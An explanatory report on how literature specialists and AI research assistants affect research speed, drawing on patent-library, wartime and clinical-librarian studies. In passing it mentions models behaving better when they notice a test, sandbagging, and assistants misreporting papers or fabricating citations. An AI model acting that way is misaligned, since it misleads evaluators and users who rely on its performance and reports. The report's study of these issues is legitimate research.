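# Literature specialists and AI research assistants in AI safety research

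## What do literature specialists and AI research assistants do, and how would a speed-up be measured?

Literature work is the part of research that involves finding out what other people have already learned. Researchers do much of it themselves, but they can hand some of it to a literature specialist or an AI research assistant. A literature specialist is a person whose job is to find, select and explain earlier research for others. An AI research assistant is a system built on a language model that searches for papers, reads them and writes answers or reports with citations.

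Language models sometimes notice that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they otherwise would. An AI safety researcher might want to remove the clues that reveal the test from a set of prompts and see whether the good behaviour persists. This is a fairly natural idea, so somebody may already have tried it. If so, the researcher would much rather find out in the first week than after three months of experiments.

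AI safety research studies how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to prevent serious harm from them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after their release, and preparing society for the failures and misuse that still occur. The organisers wanted enough investment in safety research for it to keep pace with capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful.

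METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining the AI developer Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate is uncertain, because it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, if capabilities research is speeding up, safety researchers have less time to produce their results. A literature tool that helped both kinds of research equally would bring safety results sooner but would not help safety research catch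 up with capabilities research. More research is also not always what is needed, since the Singapore agenda's contributors think that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

### The stages of literature work

The researcher with the idea about test prompts first has to frame a question. "Does removing signs of a test from the prompt change how often a language model misbehaves?" is narrow enough that two people would mostly agree on which papers answer it, while "Do models notice tests?" is too broad. The researcher also has to decide whether to include arguments as well as experiments, and whether to include grey literature, which is research published outside journals and conferences, such as forum posts and laboratory blogs.

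The next step is searching, which is partly a matter of guessing other people's vocabulary. One group may write about "evaluation awareness", while another studies "sandbagging", a model's habit of understating its abilities when it suspects a test. A search for only one of these terms can miss relevant papers that use the other. In screening, the researcher goes through the titles and abstracts, and later the full texts, to decide which papers meet the criteria. The researcher then reads the remaining papers. Data extraction means copying defined facts from each paper into a table, in this case perhaps the model, the number of prompts and the change in behaviour. Synthesis is working out what the papers show when taken together, including why two of them disagree. Somebody also has to keep up with new papers as they appear.

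In practice, people alternate between searching and reading. For example, the fourth paper a researcher reads may use a term they had not thought of, so they search again.

Researchers vary enormously in how thoroughly they do this work. A systematic review follows a protocol fixed in advance to find, screen and combine all the studies on a question. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) reports that this often takes more than a year, with much of that time spent screening tens of thousands of search results by hand for the few that qualify. A rapid review covers only the main studies and takes weeks. A researcher checking an idea usually works far less formally, and stops when the same papers keep turning up. This matters for the evidence because systematic reviewing, which has a written rule for each step, is the easiest kind of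 literature work to time and score, but most AI safety researchers don't do it.

### Who and what can take over part of it

Most of the established human roles come from medicine. A reference librarian answers questions that users bring to the library. The minimum services in the *CHLA standards for library and information services*, written for Canadian health and social services institutions, include personalised assistance, literature searching and alerts about new papers. *Emerging roles of health information professionals* describes clinical librarians, who join doctors on their rounds and often search on the spot for answers to questions about patients.

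An informationist works as a member of a clinical or research team and has training in its subject. Grefsheim, Whitmore and colleagues (2010), in *The informationist*, describe someone trained in science or medicine as well as in information science. Davidoff and Florance coined the word in 2000, but Shipman (2026), in *The I's have it*, notes that the drug company Upjohn already had an "embedded analyst" doing similar work, after a library user asked for a librarian on a drug development team. On systematic reviews, an informationist may do much more than search. *A competency framework for librarians involved in systematic reviews* describes librarians who help to refine the question and prepare the protocol, manage the data, and sometimes screen studies and write part of the manuscript.

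The distiller is a different sort of specialist, who rewrites research so that others can follow it. Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, argued that research fields accumulate a "debt" of badly explained ideas, which every newcomer must work harder to understand. A writer only has to improve an explanation once to save effort for every reader. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 28 hours in total. Olah and Carter thought that refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it, and in 2017 they saw almost nobody doing this work.

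AI tools divide up the work differently. The simplest are search engines that return papers close in meaning to the query even where the wording differs, which helps with the vocabulary problem. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to such tools, lists this method alongside programs that follow citations from one paper to the next. Question-answering tools add a written reply, usually through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the language model writes its answer from documents fetched for the question and not only from what it learned in training.

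Agents that write reports take on the longest stretch of the work. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of these systems, describes how, with little human supervision, they plan the work, gather and analyse evidence, and write a report based on sources. Some follow the stages of a formal review more closely. In *ReviewPilot* (2026), a lead agent coordinates four others as they search, screen, fetch full texts, extract data and sort the results into categories. Researchers can inspect each stage, overrule a screening decision or correct an extracted value. How much time such a system appears to save depends heavily on whether they make these checks.

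### Recall, precision and F1

One has to judge whether a search was good before asking whether it was fast. Suppose there are 40 papers relevant to the question about test prompts, and a search returns 50 papers, 30 of which are relevant.

- Recall is the share of all relevant papers that the search finds: 30 / 40 = 0.75.
- Precision is the share of the papers found that are relevant: 30 / 50 = 0.60.
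- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67.

People use the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of its two inputs. If a search returned 2,000 papers, including all 40 relevant ones, its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.02. The ordinary average of those would be a respectable-looking 0.51, while F1 would be about 0.04.

But F1 gives recall and precision equal weight, while researchers often care more about one than the other. In the example, screening out the 20 irrelevant papers takes perhaps an hour. Missing the 10 relevant papers could waste three months, because one of them may describe the experiment the researcher is about to run. If exactly one of the 40 relevant papers does so, and the search was as likely to miss that one as any other, the chance of missing it is one in four. A recall of 0.25 is enough for someone who only wants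 an introduction to the topic, provided the ten papers found are good.

In a real search, unlike this example, nobody knows the total number of relevant papers. Testers commonly use the list of included studies from a finished systematic review and treat it as complete, so a tool gets no credit for finding a relevant paper the reviewers overlooked. All three numbers also measure only the search. An assistant can find the right papers and then misreport them, or add a fabricated citation, a reference to a work that does not exist.

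### Three levels of speed-up

Shipman recounts that in the early years of MEDLARS, the computerised index of medical papers that opened in 1964, a user took a question to a search centre, the US National Library of Medicine ran the search within three weeks, and a printout came back by post. Someone who now gets a list of papers in ten seconds waits less than a hundred-thousandth as long. Medical research has plainly not sped up by a factor of 100,000, so the reduction in search time is a poor measure of how much faster research has become.

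A claim that a person or tool "speeds up research" could mean that a search task takes less time, that a whole project takes less time, or that a field advances faster.

Task speed-up is the old time divided by the new time for one task, with checking and correction counted in the new time. If a summary of the literature takes 40 hours by hand, and an assistant produces one in an hour that then needs nine hours of checking, the speed-up is 4. Without the checking, which published figures often leave out, it would appear to be 40. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites a speed-up of roughly 75 to 300 times for PaperQA2, an AI research assistant that wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes each, compared with the 10 to 40 hours that human editors report. The human times are self-reported,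 and the 8 minutes includes no time for a person to verify the article. The paper also warns that reported accelerations need to account for validation.

Averages can mislead here too. *Queue & AI* (2026), a study of how AI changes the flow of work, describes AI as lowering the average time per job while making very long jobs more common, because some output comes back as rework. A reviewer who saves an hour on each of nine questions but spends two extra days reworking the tenth has lost time overall.

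The comparison also has to be at equal quality. Suppose a librarian finds 30 of the 40 relevant papers in ten hours and an assistant finds 20 of them in one. The assistant is not ten times as fast, because it found fewer papers. A fair comparison would add the time needed to get from 20 papers to 30, by whatever method, and the last few papers are usually the hardest to find. The assistant only has to match human reviewers, who also make mistakes. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite studies in which about 15% of the data items extracted by humans contained errors, most of them minor. Their own project, CESAR, tests several AI tools at once against a shared control group, so it measures speed and reliability in the same comparison.

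Asking people how much time they saved is easier than running a trial, but much less trustworthy. In an early-2025 study by METR, people overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. Trials have also become harder to run. When METR (2026) tried to repeat its experiment with software developers, more of them declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who ran several AI agents at once could not reliably report how long any single task took.

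**Projects.** Project speed-up is the old time divided by the new time for a whole research project, of which literature work is one part. Faster literature work speeds up the project only to the extent that literature work was taking up its time, and people disagree about how much time that is. The eight senior biomedical researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted rated "knowledge synthesis" among the least time-consuming parts of projects that had lasted six years on average. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an essay on handing research to AI agents, puts comprehensive literature surveys among the phases that take the most calendar time, and expects agents to cut them from weeks to days. The essay acknowledges that nobody has yet tested this in a controlled way. Both could be right about their own fields, because a laboratory that waits months for samples spends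 its time differently from a group that works entirely on computers.

Programming shows the same difference between speeding up one task and speeding up the whole job, and the measurements there are better. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of the job, so research output need not have risen as much. Assuming the code was as good as before, Kwa's models still estimated that each researcher's effective output had more than doubled, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling. A big speed-up in one task can therefore produce a smaller but real speed-up in the whole job.

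People also change what they do when a task becomes faster. METR (2026) describes an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pieces of code, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for code. The old day's work now takes six hours, a speed-up of 1.33. But the engineer keeps working for eight hours and writes eight pieces of code, which together with the documents would once have taken twelve hours, a speed-up of 1.5. Under simple assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two. The gap widens when a task takes almost no time. This could happen with literature summaries, since a researcher may request ten reports that would each have taken a week by hand, but need only one of them. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of the increase in value were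 between 1.4 and 2 times.

A field advances faster when its researchers collectively reach sound results sooner. Faster projects help only if other people can absorb their results. All eight experts in the biomedical study rated the scientific community's ability to assimilate new tools as at least a moderate limit on acceleration, and six called it major or crucial. Everyone will also have more to read if every group writes papers faster.

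The field can also gain when no individual project gets faster. Suppose that on the second day, a librarian shows the researcher with the test prompts that another group ran the experiment last year. The researcher drops the idea and has three months for other work, but a study that timed only finished projects would miss this gain. A distiller's work also helps the field, because it takes one person's time and saves everybody else a little of theirs. Measuring such gains requires following many researchers over years. It is hard to randomly assign whole fields to have good or bad libraries, so the best evidence of field-level effects comes from events that happened to give some researchers, but not others, access to earlier work.

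## How much does finding earlier work hold research back?

One such event was the spread of patent libraries across the United States. A patent explains how an invention works, so other inventors can learn from it, but before the internet few people could easily read the full collection. The US Patent and Trademark Office kept it in Washington, and in 1975 only 20 libraries elsewhere had a patent collection, mostly in the industrial Midwest and along the East Coast. Inventors who lived far from these places had to travel, pay a patent agent, or rely on a weekly gazette that printed a short abstract and one drawing of each invention.

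### When access improves

From 1975 the Patent Office worked towards a patent library in every state, which it achieved in 1997. It gave the official title to existing libraries that applied, set aside space, and trained some staff to help the public search.

Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared 45 of these new patent libraries with 267 libraries in the same states that already handled government documents but had no patent collection. They counted successful patent applications from inventors within 15 miles of each library, roughly as far as a typical user travelled. The counts covered the five years before and the five years after the patent library opened. They then subtracted the change around the comparison libraries from the change around the patent libraries. A recession or new law that affected the whole state should have affected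 both groups and so cancelled out.

Before the libraries opened, patenting had followed the same trend in both groups of regions. Afterwards, the regions with a new patent library gained 3.2 more patents a year per 100,000 residents than the comparison regions, a rise of 18% on an average of 17.8. When Furman and colleagues chose the comparison regions in other ways, they found rises of between 8% and 20%. That range understates the uncertainty because it reflects only the choice of comparison regions. The main estimate has a standard error of 1.5 patents, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a rise of about a third.

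The effect does not seem to arise from libraries applying for the title because their regions were about to boom. The librarians whom Furman and colleagues interviewed gave more ordinary reasons, such as the appeal of an annual training course in Washington, and Honolulu and Big Rapids, Michigan, had patent libraries before San Francisco did. As a stricter test, Furman and colleagues compared regions that had just received a patent library only with regions that would receive one later, and still found a rise of about 13%. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant between 15 and 50 miles from a library, and there was no sign of it beyond 50 miles, which is what we would expect if people had to visit the library to benefit.

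The wording of the new patents suggests that inventors used the library to pick up ideas from elsewhere and build on them. More than half of the increase in patenting came from patents containing a word that was new to the region's patents but had appeared in other American patents. Patents containing only words already familiar in the region did not increase significantly, and neither did patents with words new to the whole country. Meeting new partners at the library probably doesn't explain most of the increase, since established teams and repeat inventors increased their patenting by 22%, nearly as much as the 25% rise among new teams. Help from staff with applications is also an unlikely explanation, because the rules allowed them to help only with searching.

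The increase was also largest in chemistry, where a patent often shows the exact structure of a molecule. In a survey that Furman and colleagues cite, inventors in chemistry said reading patents had saved them 25 hours on average, compared with three hours for inventors in electrical engineering.

The antibiotic Zithromax shows how much a single document can matter. Pfizer had been looking for a better relative of erythromycin since 1974. By 1980 it had tested more than 2,000 compounds, run eight human trials, and was close to giving up. Then its chemists, searching at the Patent Office in Washington, came across a patent from the Yugoslav company Pliva for a molecule with the properties they wanted. Pfizer applied for a patent on a modified version only six months after Pliva's was published, and annual sales of Zithromax later peaked at $2 billion. This is one spectacular case, though,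 and people rarely write about patent searches that found nothing.

The patent library study is partly a study of literature specialists, since every library had to provide trained staff. In 1991 the average library spent about $43,000 on salaries for the service and about $14,000 on other expenses. The 18% therefore combines the effects of the documents, the search tools and the people who helped visitors use them.

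In an earlier version of the study, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2018) put the rise at 17% and found that it disappeared after the internet arrived. They added on VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, that the effect had been strongest once the libraries had computer databases for searching patents. These findings fit the idea that the rise came from access to patents. When everyone can search patents from home, living near a patent library is no longer an advantage, even if access is as valuable as ever. The disappearance of the effect is less encouraging for specialists, because the libraries still help people with difficult searches, and that help alone apparently did not visibly raise local patenting. I would not put much weight on this, because the study could not separate the effect of the staff from that of the documents.

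Access can also improve when someone explains a topic in a widely read source. Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, tested this with a randomised trial. They paid PhD students $100 per article to write about graduate-level chemistry topics missing from Wikipedia. In January 2015 they posted a randomly chosen half of the 43 articles and held back the rest. They then measured how closely the wording of papers in 50 chemistry journals resembled each article, giving more weight to rare words.

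Over the following months, chemists' wording drifted slightly away from the articles that Thompson and Hanley had held back. Relative to that drift, it moved 0.12 percentage points towards the articles they had posted, which they translate into about one in every 830 meaningful words. The change in any one paper was small, but the articles were only about 240 words long and the change was spread over thousands of papers.

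This is close to a trial of what a distiller does, and it shows that a good explanation reaches working scientists, but not that they did better science as a result. Thompson and Hanley found that the wording changed in introductions, results and conclusions, but not significantly in methods sections. However, they looked only at papers published three to nine months after the posting, and the chemists had probably planned most of those experiments earlier. Papers related to the posted articles received no more or fewer citations than papers related to the unposted ones. Thompson and Hanley learned little from a second round with 45 econometrics articles, because each drew only about 100 views a month, compared with 4,400 for the chemistry articles.

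### When access is lost

The First World War disrupted scientists' access to research from abroad. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured journal delays using the arrival dates that Harvard's librarians stamped on each issue. A leading German journal of analytical chemistry took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war and about 500 in 1917. After the war, scientists from the Allied countries boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926, and the journal was still arriving about 100 days late in the early 1920s.

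Scientists on each side of the war largely stopped citing new work from the other. Compared with citations to research from their own country, the share going to recent enemy research fell by about 85%. It seems more likely that they had not seen the new papers than that they ignored them out of spite, because citations to the enemy's pre-war papers did not fall in the same way.

To find out whether this harmed their own research, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. Some fields had depended on the enemy's best work much more than others. Among American biochemists, 32% of pre-war citations to the most influential research went to work from the opposing camp, mainly Germany, compared with 6% among American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 a group like the biochemists published about 33% fewer papers a year in leading journals, relative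 to a group like the biologists. Scientists who had relied on foreign research also produced less work that led to Nobel Prize nominations.

A war disrupts research in many ways, so Iaria and colleagues tested other explanations for their result. It held when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, and when they accounted for each country's war deaths. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died at an unusual rate. A similar pattern appeared within the United States, where there was no fighting.

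These checks make it likely that isolation caused the damage, but isolated scientists lost conversations and contacts as well as journals. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, and only seven between 1915 and 1918. The affected scientists' relative output also had not recovered by 1930, although German journals were reaching Harvard almost on time again by 1927. The 33% is therefore probably too high an estimate of the value of reading alone.

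The study is more informative about which papers matter. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign research, judged by later citations, lost about twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%. The number of papers published also fell far more among the more productive half of scientists than among the less productive half. Recall would not reflect the greater importance of top papers, because it counts every relevant paper equally.

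### What researchers miss

Researchers also overlook work that they could have read. These omissions are easier to count in medicine, where a meta-analysis pools the results of trials on the same question and so lists the earlier trials that each later one could have cited. *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research* (Robinson and Goodman, 2011) used 227 meta-analyses to check 1,523 trials published between 1963 and 2004. The median trial report cited 21% of the earlier trials. Among the 1,101 trials with at least five earlier trials to cite, 23% cited none of them and another 23% cited just one. The median number cited stayed at two however many earlier trials there were.

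Researchers who don't cite an earlier trial may still have considered it when planning their own, as Robinson and Goodman acknowledge. Protocols, which set out the plan for a trial, are somewhat better evidence of what researchers knew at the start. According to *The citation of relevant systematic reviews and randomised trials*, only 41% of published protocols cited a systematic review or an earlier trial that had informed the design, though some researchers may have read more than they cited.

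Clinical trials have become more likely to cite earlier reviews. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021*, examined 4,003 trials, each published at least two years after a relevant systematic review became available. The share citing any systematic review rose from 35.5% in 2007–2008 to 71.8% in 2020–2021. One review can cover dozens of trials, so a report that cites only two earlier trials may now be less of a concern if it also cites a review. Still, more than a quarter of the most recent trials cited no review. Trials in journals that explicitly asked for such a citation were not significantly more likely to include one.

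A discovery can go unnoticed even when everyone has read the papers in their own field, because half of it is in one field and half in another. Don Swanson, an information scientist, called this "undiscovered public knowledge". His best-known example concerns Raynaud's disease, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold.

As *EpiphaNet* recounts, Swanson began with papers on Raynaud's. A few reported that patients had unusually thick blood and red blood cells that did not bend easily. He then searched for papers that discussed these properties of blood but did not mention Raynaud's, and found that fish oil in the diet makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Fish oil also makes platelets less likely to clump, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, while in Raynaud's patients they tend to clump more. Together,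 the papers suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

Nobody had proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's until Swanson did, entirely from reading. Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, set 25 articles on fish oil and blood beside 34 on blood and Raynaud's, and showed that citations did not reveal the connection. A researcher could have followed references from one Raynaud's paper to the next indefinitely without reaching fish oil. Swanson later pointed to support from a small controlled trial of 32 patients, reported in 1988 with the conclusion that fish oil might help patients tolerate cold.

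Gordon and Lindsay (1996) reproduced Swanson's discovery by computer, using statistics on the words in medical abstracts and other database records, but they already knew what they were looking for. A later study, *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, ranked possible hidden links to Raynaud's by the number of connections they shared, and fish oil came 1,025th. Magnesium, which Swanson had linked to migraine in the same way, came 166th on the migraine list. These low positions show that generating possible connections is much easier than recognising the good ones. They do not count against Swanson's method, because he had not used this kind of open-ended ranking.

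### When there is too much to read

As knowledge accumulates, each new researcher has more to learn before adding anything. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the "burden of knowledge". People can respond by training for longer, or by specialising more narrowly and relying on colleagues for the rest. Jones (2009) found signs of both among inventors. Over time, inventors were older at their first invention, worked in narrower areas and formed larger teams. Narrower specialists are more likely to miss a connection like Swanson's, because fewer of them know both fields.

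A growing literature may slow a field in another way. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In fields that published more papers each year, citations were more concentrated on already famous papers, and the most-cited papers changed more slowly. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers fall back on well-known work, so new ideas often get too little attention to spread. Their evidence is a correlation, and large fields may differ from small ones in other ways. But if they are right, helping every researcher to write papers faster could make a field slower to take up new ideas.

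Researchers seem to spend a fairly small part of their time reading papers. *Scientists may be reaching a peak in reading habits* (Van Noorden, 2014) reports a 2012 survey in which American scientists and social scientists estimated that they read 22 articles a month, at a little over half an hour each. That comes to about 12 hours, or 7% of a 160-hour working month. If an assistant did all of this reading instantly and equally well, projects would go only about 1.08 times as fast. The 7% estimate leaves out time spent searching, relies on people's memories, and predates AI research assistants, so the share today could be quite different.

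However, the time spent reading is a poor measure of its value. The 25 hours that inventors in chemistry said they saved is little compared with the months or years an invention can take, and Pfizer's chemists gained far more than that from one patent. Jack Kilby, who co-invented the integrated circuit, read patents in the hope that "maybe a millionth of it will be useful". If the benefits are this uneven, a tool that saves everyone an hour a week may be worth less than one that occasionally finds a paper its user would never have seen.

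### From no access to faster searching

The patent libraries and the wartime boycott changed what people could read. Before a patent library opened nearby, many inventors probably never looked at the patents they needed, because finding out whether there were any would have taken a day's travel. For someone who can already search millions of papers from a desk, cutting a search from three hours to ten minutes saves nearly three hours, but it adds nothing to what they know if the longer search would have found the same papers. The 18% rise in patenting and the 33% fall in biochemists' output are therefore poor forecasts of what an AI research assistant could do.

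The gain could still be large where people have access to earlier work but don't use it. Iaria and colleagues argue that the main difficulty today is picking out the best research from the millions of papers published each year. Many of the trial authors who cited two earlier trials could presumably have found more, and a librarian or an AI research assistant might have shown them the rest. None of these studies tested whether faster searching leads people to find more or just to finish sooner.

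## Do librarians who answer questions on request save time?

When a librarian does the searching, the person who asked may save time or get an answer to a question they would otherwise have dropped. Both happened in a randomised trial in Ottawa, where librarians answered 1,889 questions from family doctors and other primary care staff between October 2005 and April 2006. *Just-in-Time Information Improved Decision-Making in Primary Care* (McGowan, Hogg and colleagues, 2008) concluded that the service saved clinicians time, but the paper's figures suggest that its main effect was to get more questions answered.

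### A trial that randomised questions

Eighty-eight clinicians took part, 82 of them physicians. They sent their questions from a BlackBerry or a website while seeing patients. A librarian searched the literature and sent back one good source, or two if the sources conflicted. The reply usually came quickly enough for the patient to wait.

McGowan and colleagues randomised questions rather than clinicians. A computer assigned 1,417 questions to receive an answer and 472 to a control group. Within a minute of sending a control question, the clinician got a message that no answer would come. The librarians answered the control questions too, but software withheld those answers. The librarians never knew which answers reached clinicians, so they could not try harder on those. Each clinician also had questions in both groups, so a few unusually keen searchers could not easily distort the comparison.

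The clinicians had learned to ask questions that named the patient, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome, such as "In adults with migraine, does drug A prevent more attacks than drug B?" The service accepted only questions that a librarian could answer within 20 minutes and excluded questions about drug doses. About 85% of the questions were of the simplest type. The clinicians had a year to get used to the service before the trial began.

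The librarians took an average of 13.68 minutes per question. Clinicians who looked for an answer to a control question themselves took an average of 20.29 minutes. Software timed the librarians, while the clinicians reported their own times in a survey a day later. The 95% confidence interval for the clinicians' average is narrow, from 18.72 to 21.86 minutes, but it doesn't account for memory errors.

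Ganshorn (2009) called this trial "perhaps the best example of a clinical trial of library services to date" in *A Librarian Consultation Service Improves Decision-Making and Saves Time*, an appraisal written for other librarians. Ganshorn noted that the practices were chosen for their convenient location, but accepted that the service saved time. The Medical Library Association states in *Aim for Excellence*, a page promoting medical librarians, that librarians responded "6.61 minutes more quickly" than health professionals, which is just 20.29 minus 13.68.

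### Faster answers, but more work

However, clinicians tried to find an answer to only 40.5% of the control questions. They took no further action on another 25.4%, and dealt with others in ways such as asking a colleague or referring the patient to a specialist. Averaged over all the control questions, they therefore spent 0.405 × 20.29 ≈ 8.2 minutes searching, less than the librarians' 13.7.

Physicians also still looked up 17.1% of the questions that librarians had answered, according to a later economic study of the service, *A Cost-Consequences Analysis of a Primary Care Librarian Question and Answering Service* (McGowan, Hogg and colleagues, 2012). If those searches took as long as the others, they add about 3.5 minutes per question on average.

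| Average minutes per question | Without a librarian's answer | With a librarian's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's own searching | 8.2 | 3.5 |
| Librarian's work | 0 | 13.7 |
| Total | 8.2 | 17.2 |

On these figures, the total time spent searching roughly doubled. The table leaves out the time of colleagues whom clinicians consulted, but that time is too little to explain the difference. Clinicians took about 10% of the control questions to a colleague, in person or by phone. Even if each conversation had taken two people 20 minutes each, these conversations would have added only four minutes to the average time per control question.

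The clinicians themselves saved about 4.7 minutes per question, or 10 to 15 minutes a month each at two or three questions a month. This is probably an overestimate, because it leaves out the time it takes to write a question and read the answer. Clinicians also wrote out the control questions, which they would not have had to do without a library service, so comparing the two groups doesn't measure the time spent writing.

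The librarians may still have answered faster. Dividing the clinicians' average time (20.29) by the librarians' (13.68) gives a task speed-up of about 1.5, but the librarians' average includes all the questions, while the clinicians' includes only those they chose to pursue. The speed-up would be smaller if the clinicians mostly pursued hard questions, and larger if they mostly pursued easy ones. The trial could have settled this, because the librarians had worked on the same control questions. McGowan and colleagues ran a statistical model that included both times but, as Ganshorn notes, did not report its coefficients.

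So each answer probably took less work, but the total work went up because there were many more answers. Much the same happens when an engineer writes more code because AI makes coding faster. Whether this is good depends on what the extra answers are worth.

Clinicians seem to leave many questions unanswered in ordinary practice too. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* cites three American studies in which they left 45%, 64% and 70% of their questions unanswered. Some of these questions presumably didn't matter much, since a doctor can often treat a patient well without knowing the answer. But looking things up can make a difference. The same paper cites an experiment in which a literature search system raised clinicians' share of correct answers from 29% to 50%.

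### How good were the answers?

The Ottawa clinicians rated 63% of the librarians' answers as having a highly positive impact, meaning that the answer had improved a decision, taught them something or reminded them of something they had forgotten. They gave only 15% of the control questions this rating. They knew which questions the librarians had answered, so gratitude for the help may have raised their ratings. McGowan and colleagues did not report any independent check on whether the answers were correct.

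The control group's ratings are also easy to misread. Clinicians rated 212 of the control questions (45%) negatively, which McGowan and colleagues took to mean that the clinicians' own searching had been unproductive. But the clinicians had searched for answers to only about 191 of the control questions, so some of the negative ratings must be for questions that nobody had tried to look up. In 205 of the 212 cases, the complaint was "too little or no information", as one would expect from someone who had no answer. Nobody in either group rated any information as potentially harmful.

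A fairer comparison would include only the 191 control questions whose answers clinicians had searched for. The published figures don't show how many of these received highly positive ratings, but even if all 70 such ratings in the control group came from them, the share would be 37%. The librarians' 63% still looks considerably better, and clinicians' failure to search explains at most about half of the gap.

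### What did the time cost?

Fifteen minutes of a librarian's time cost about $7.15 in salary, compared with $20.75 to $27.69 for a physician's (all in Canadian dollars). The Medical Library Association's page reports the difference, at least $13.60, as the saving per search. That saving applies only when a librarian's answer replaced a 15-minute search by a physician, and most answers didn't. The 4.7 minutes that physicians actually saved were worth between $6.60 and $8.80 at these salaries. The service therefore roughly broke even on salaries, provided the librarians were paid only for the minutes they spent on questions.

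In practice, a service has to pay its librarians while they wait for questions. The 2012 analysis estimates that the Ottawa librarians spent about 13% of their time answering, and puts the full cost, including equipment and administration, at $38.20 per answer. The estimated benefit was $11.55. Almost all of this was physicians' saved time, which the analysis valued at $132 an hour, based on the fees that the government pays for visits. Fewer referrals to specialists contributed 97 cents. Diagnostic tests and follow-up appointments did not fall significantly.

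The $38.20 is the cost per answer that reached a clinician. Spread over all 1,889 questions, the cost is about $29 per question, still well above the benefit. McGowan and colleagues calculate that it would fall to $5.70 if the librarians were busy 90% of the time. However, questions arrive at irregular intervals, so two or three librarians who are that busy will usually have a queue. A standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of roughly 20 minutes to an hour before anyone starts on a question, and by then the patient would probably have gone home. A national service with 70 librarians, which the analysis also considers, would largely avoid these waits because one of the librarians would nearly always be about to finish a question.

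The analysis estimates how many extra patients doctors could see by assuming that every answer saves a physician the full 20.29 minutes. It concludes that a national service would be equivalent to adding 135 full-time family doctors. Yet its cost calculation gives each answer only a 23.4% chance of saving a search (40.5% minus 17.1%). Applying that figure here reduces the 135 doctors to about 32. Nobody recorded what the Ottawa doctors did with the time they saved. In the exit survey, 52 of the 72 respondents said they would use such a service, but only 24 were willing to pay for it.

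### Librarians in hospitals

The wider evidence also leans towards time savings for clinicians, but there isn't much of it. In *Effects of librarian-provided services in healthcare settings*, Perrier, Farrell and colleagues (2014) reviewed the studies published up to June 2013 and concluded that services to clinicians saved time and provided relevant information. Of the 22 studies, 15 were about teaching trainees to search. In an appraisal of the review, *A Systematic Review of Librarian-Provided Services Delivered in Healthcare Settings*, Stovold (2015) notes that only five studies measured outcomes that mattered to clinicians, such as whether a search influenced a decision, and two of those five found no significant difference. Most of the 22 studies had a moderate to high risk of bias.

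Another randomised trial suggests that an answer from a librarian can even lead clinicians to search more. In *A randomized effectiveness trial of a clinical informatics consult service*, Mulvaney, Bickman and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned requests from intensive care staff at an American university hospital. Librarians supplied key papers and a written synthesis for some requests and nothing for the others. *Clinical Informatics Consult Service Positively Affects Some Clinical Decisions in the ICU* (Kelson, 2009) reports that 70.2% of clinicians who received this help also searched for themselves, compared with 36.8% of those who received none.

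In Ottawa, by contrast, an answer usually ended the search. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the requests were different. The intensive care staff waited between half a day and a week for a reply, and 65% of their requests were mainly to bring themselves up to date. Someone who wants to learn about a subject may well read further after a good summary. The service also made clinicians more likely to report using a new or different treatment. The estimated odds were eight times as high, but the confidence interval runs from 1.04 to 64, so the size of the effect is almost unknown.

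Clinical librarians on hospital rounds also seem to prompt more questions. In *Evaluating the impact of clinical librarians on clinical questions during inpatient rounds*, Brian, Orlov and colleagues (2018) observed teams at a Chicago hospital for 25 days with a librarian and 25 days without. With the librarian present, the median number of questions rose from three to five a day, and the number answered from two to three. The teams spent about three and a half minutes a day asking and answering questions aloud, up from about one and a half. The rounds took almost the same time per patient, 11.8 minutes with the librarian and 11.7 without.

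The questions also improved. A librarian who did not know on which days the students had help gave the best question from each day a score out of 12, and the average rose from 2.6 without help to 6.3 with it. Brian and colleagues did not assign the days at random, and the student who chose the best question knew whether the librarian had been there, but these problems seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

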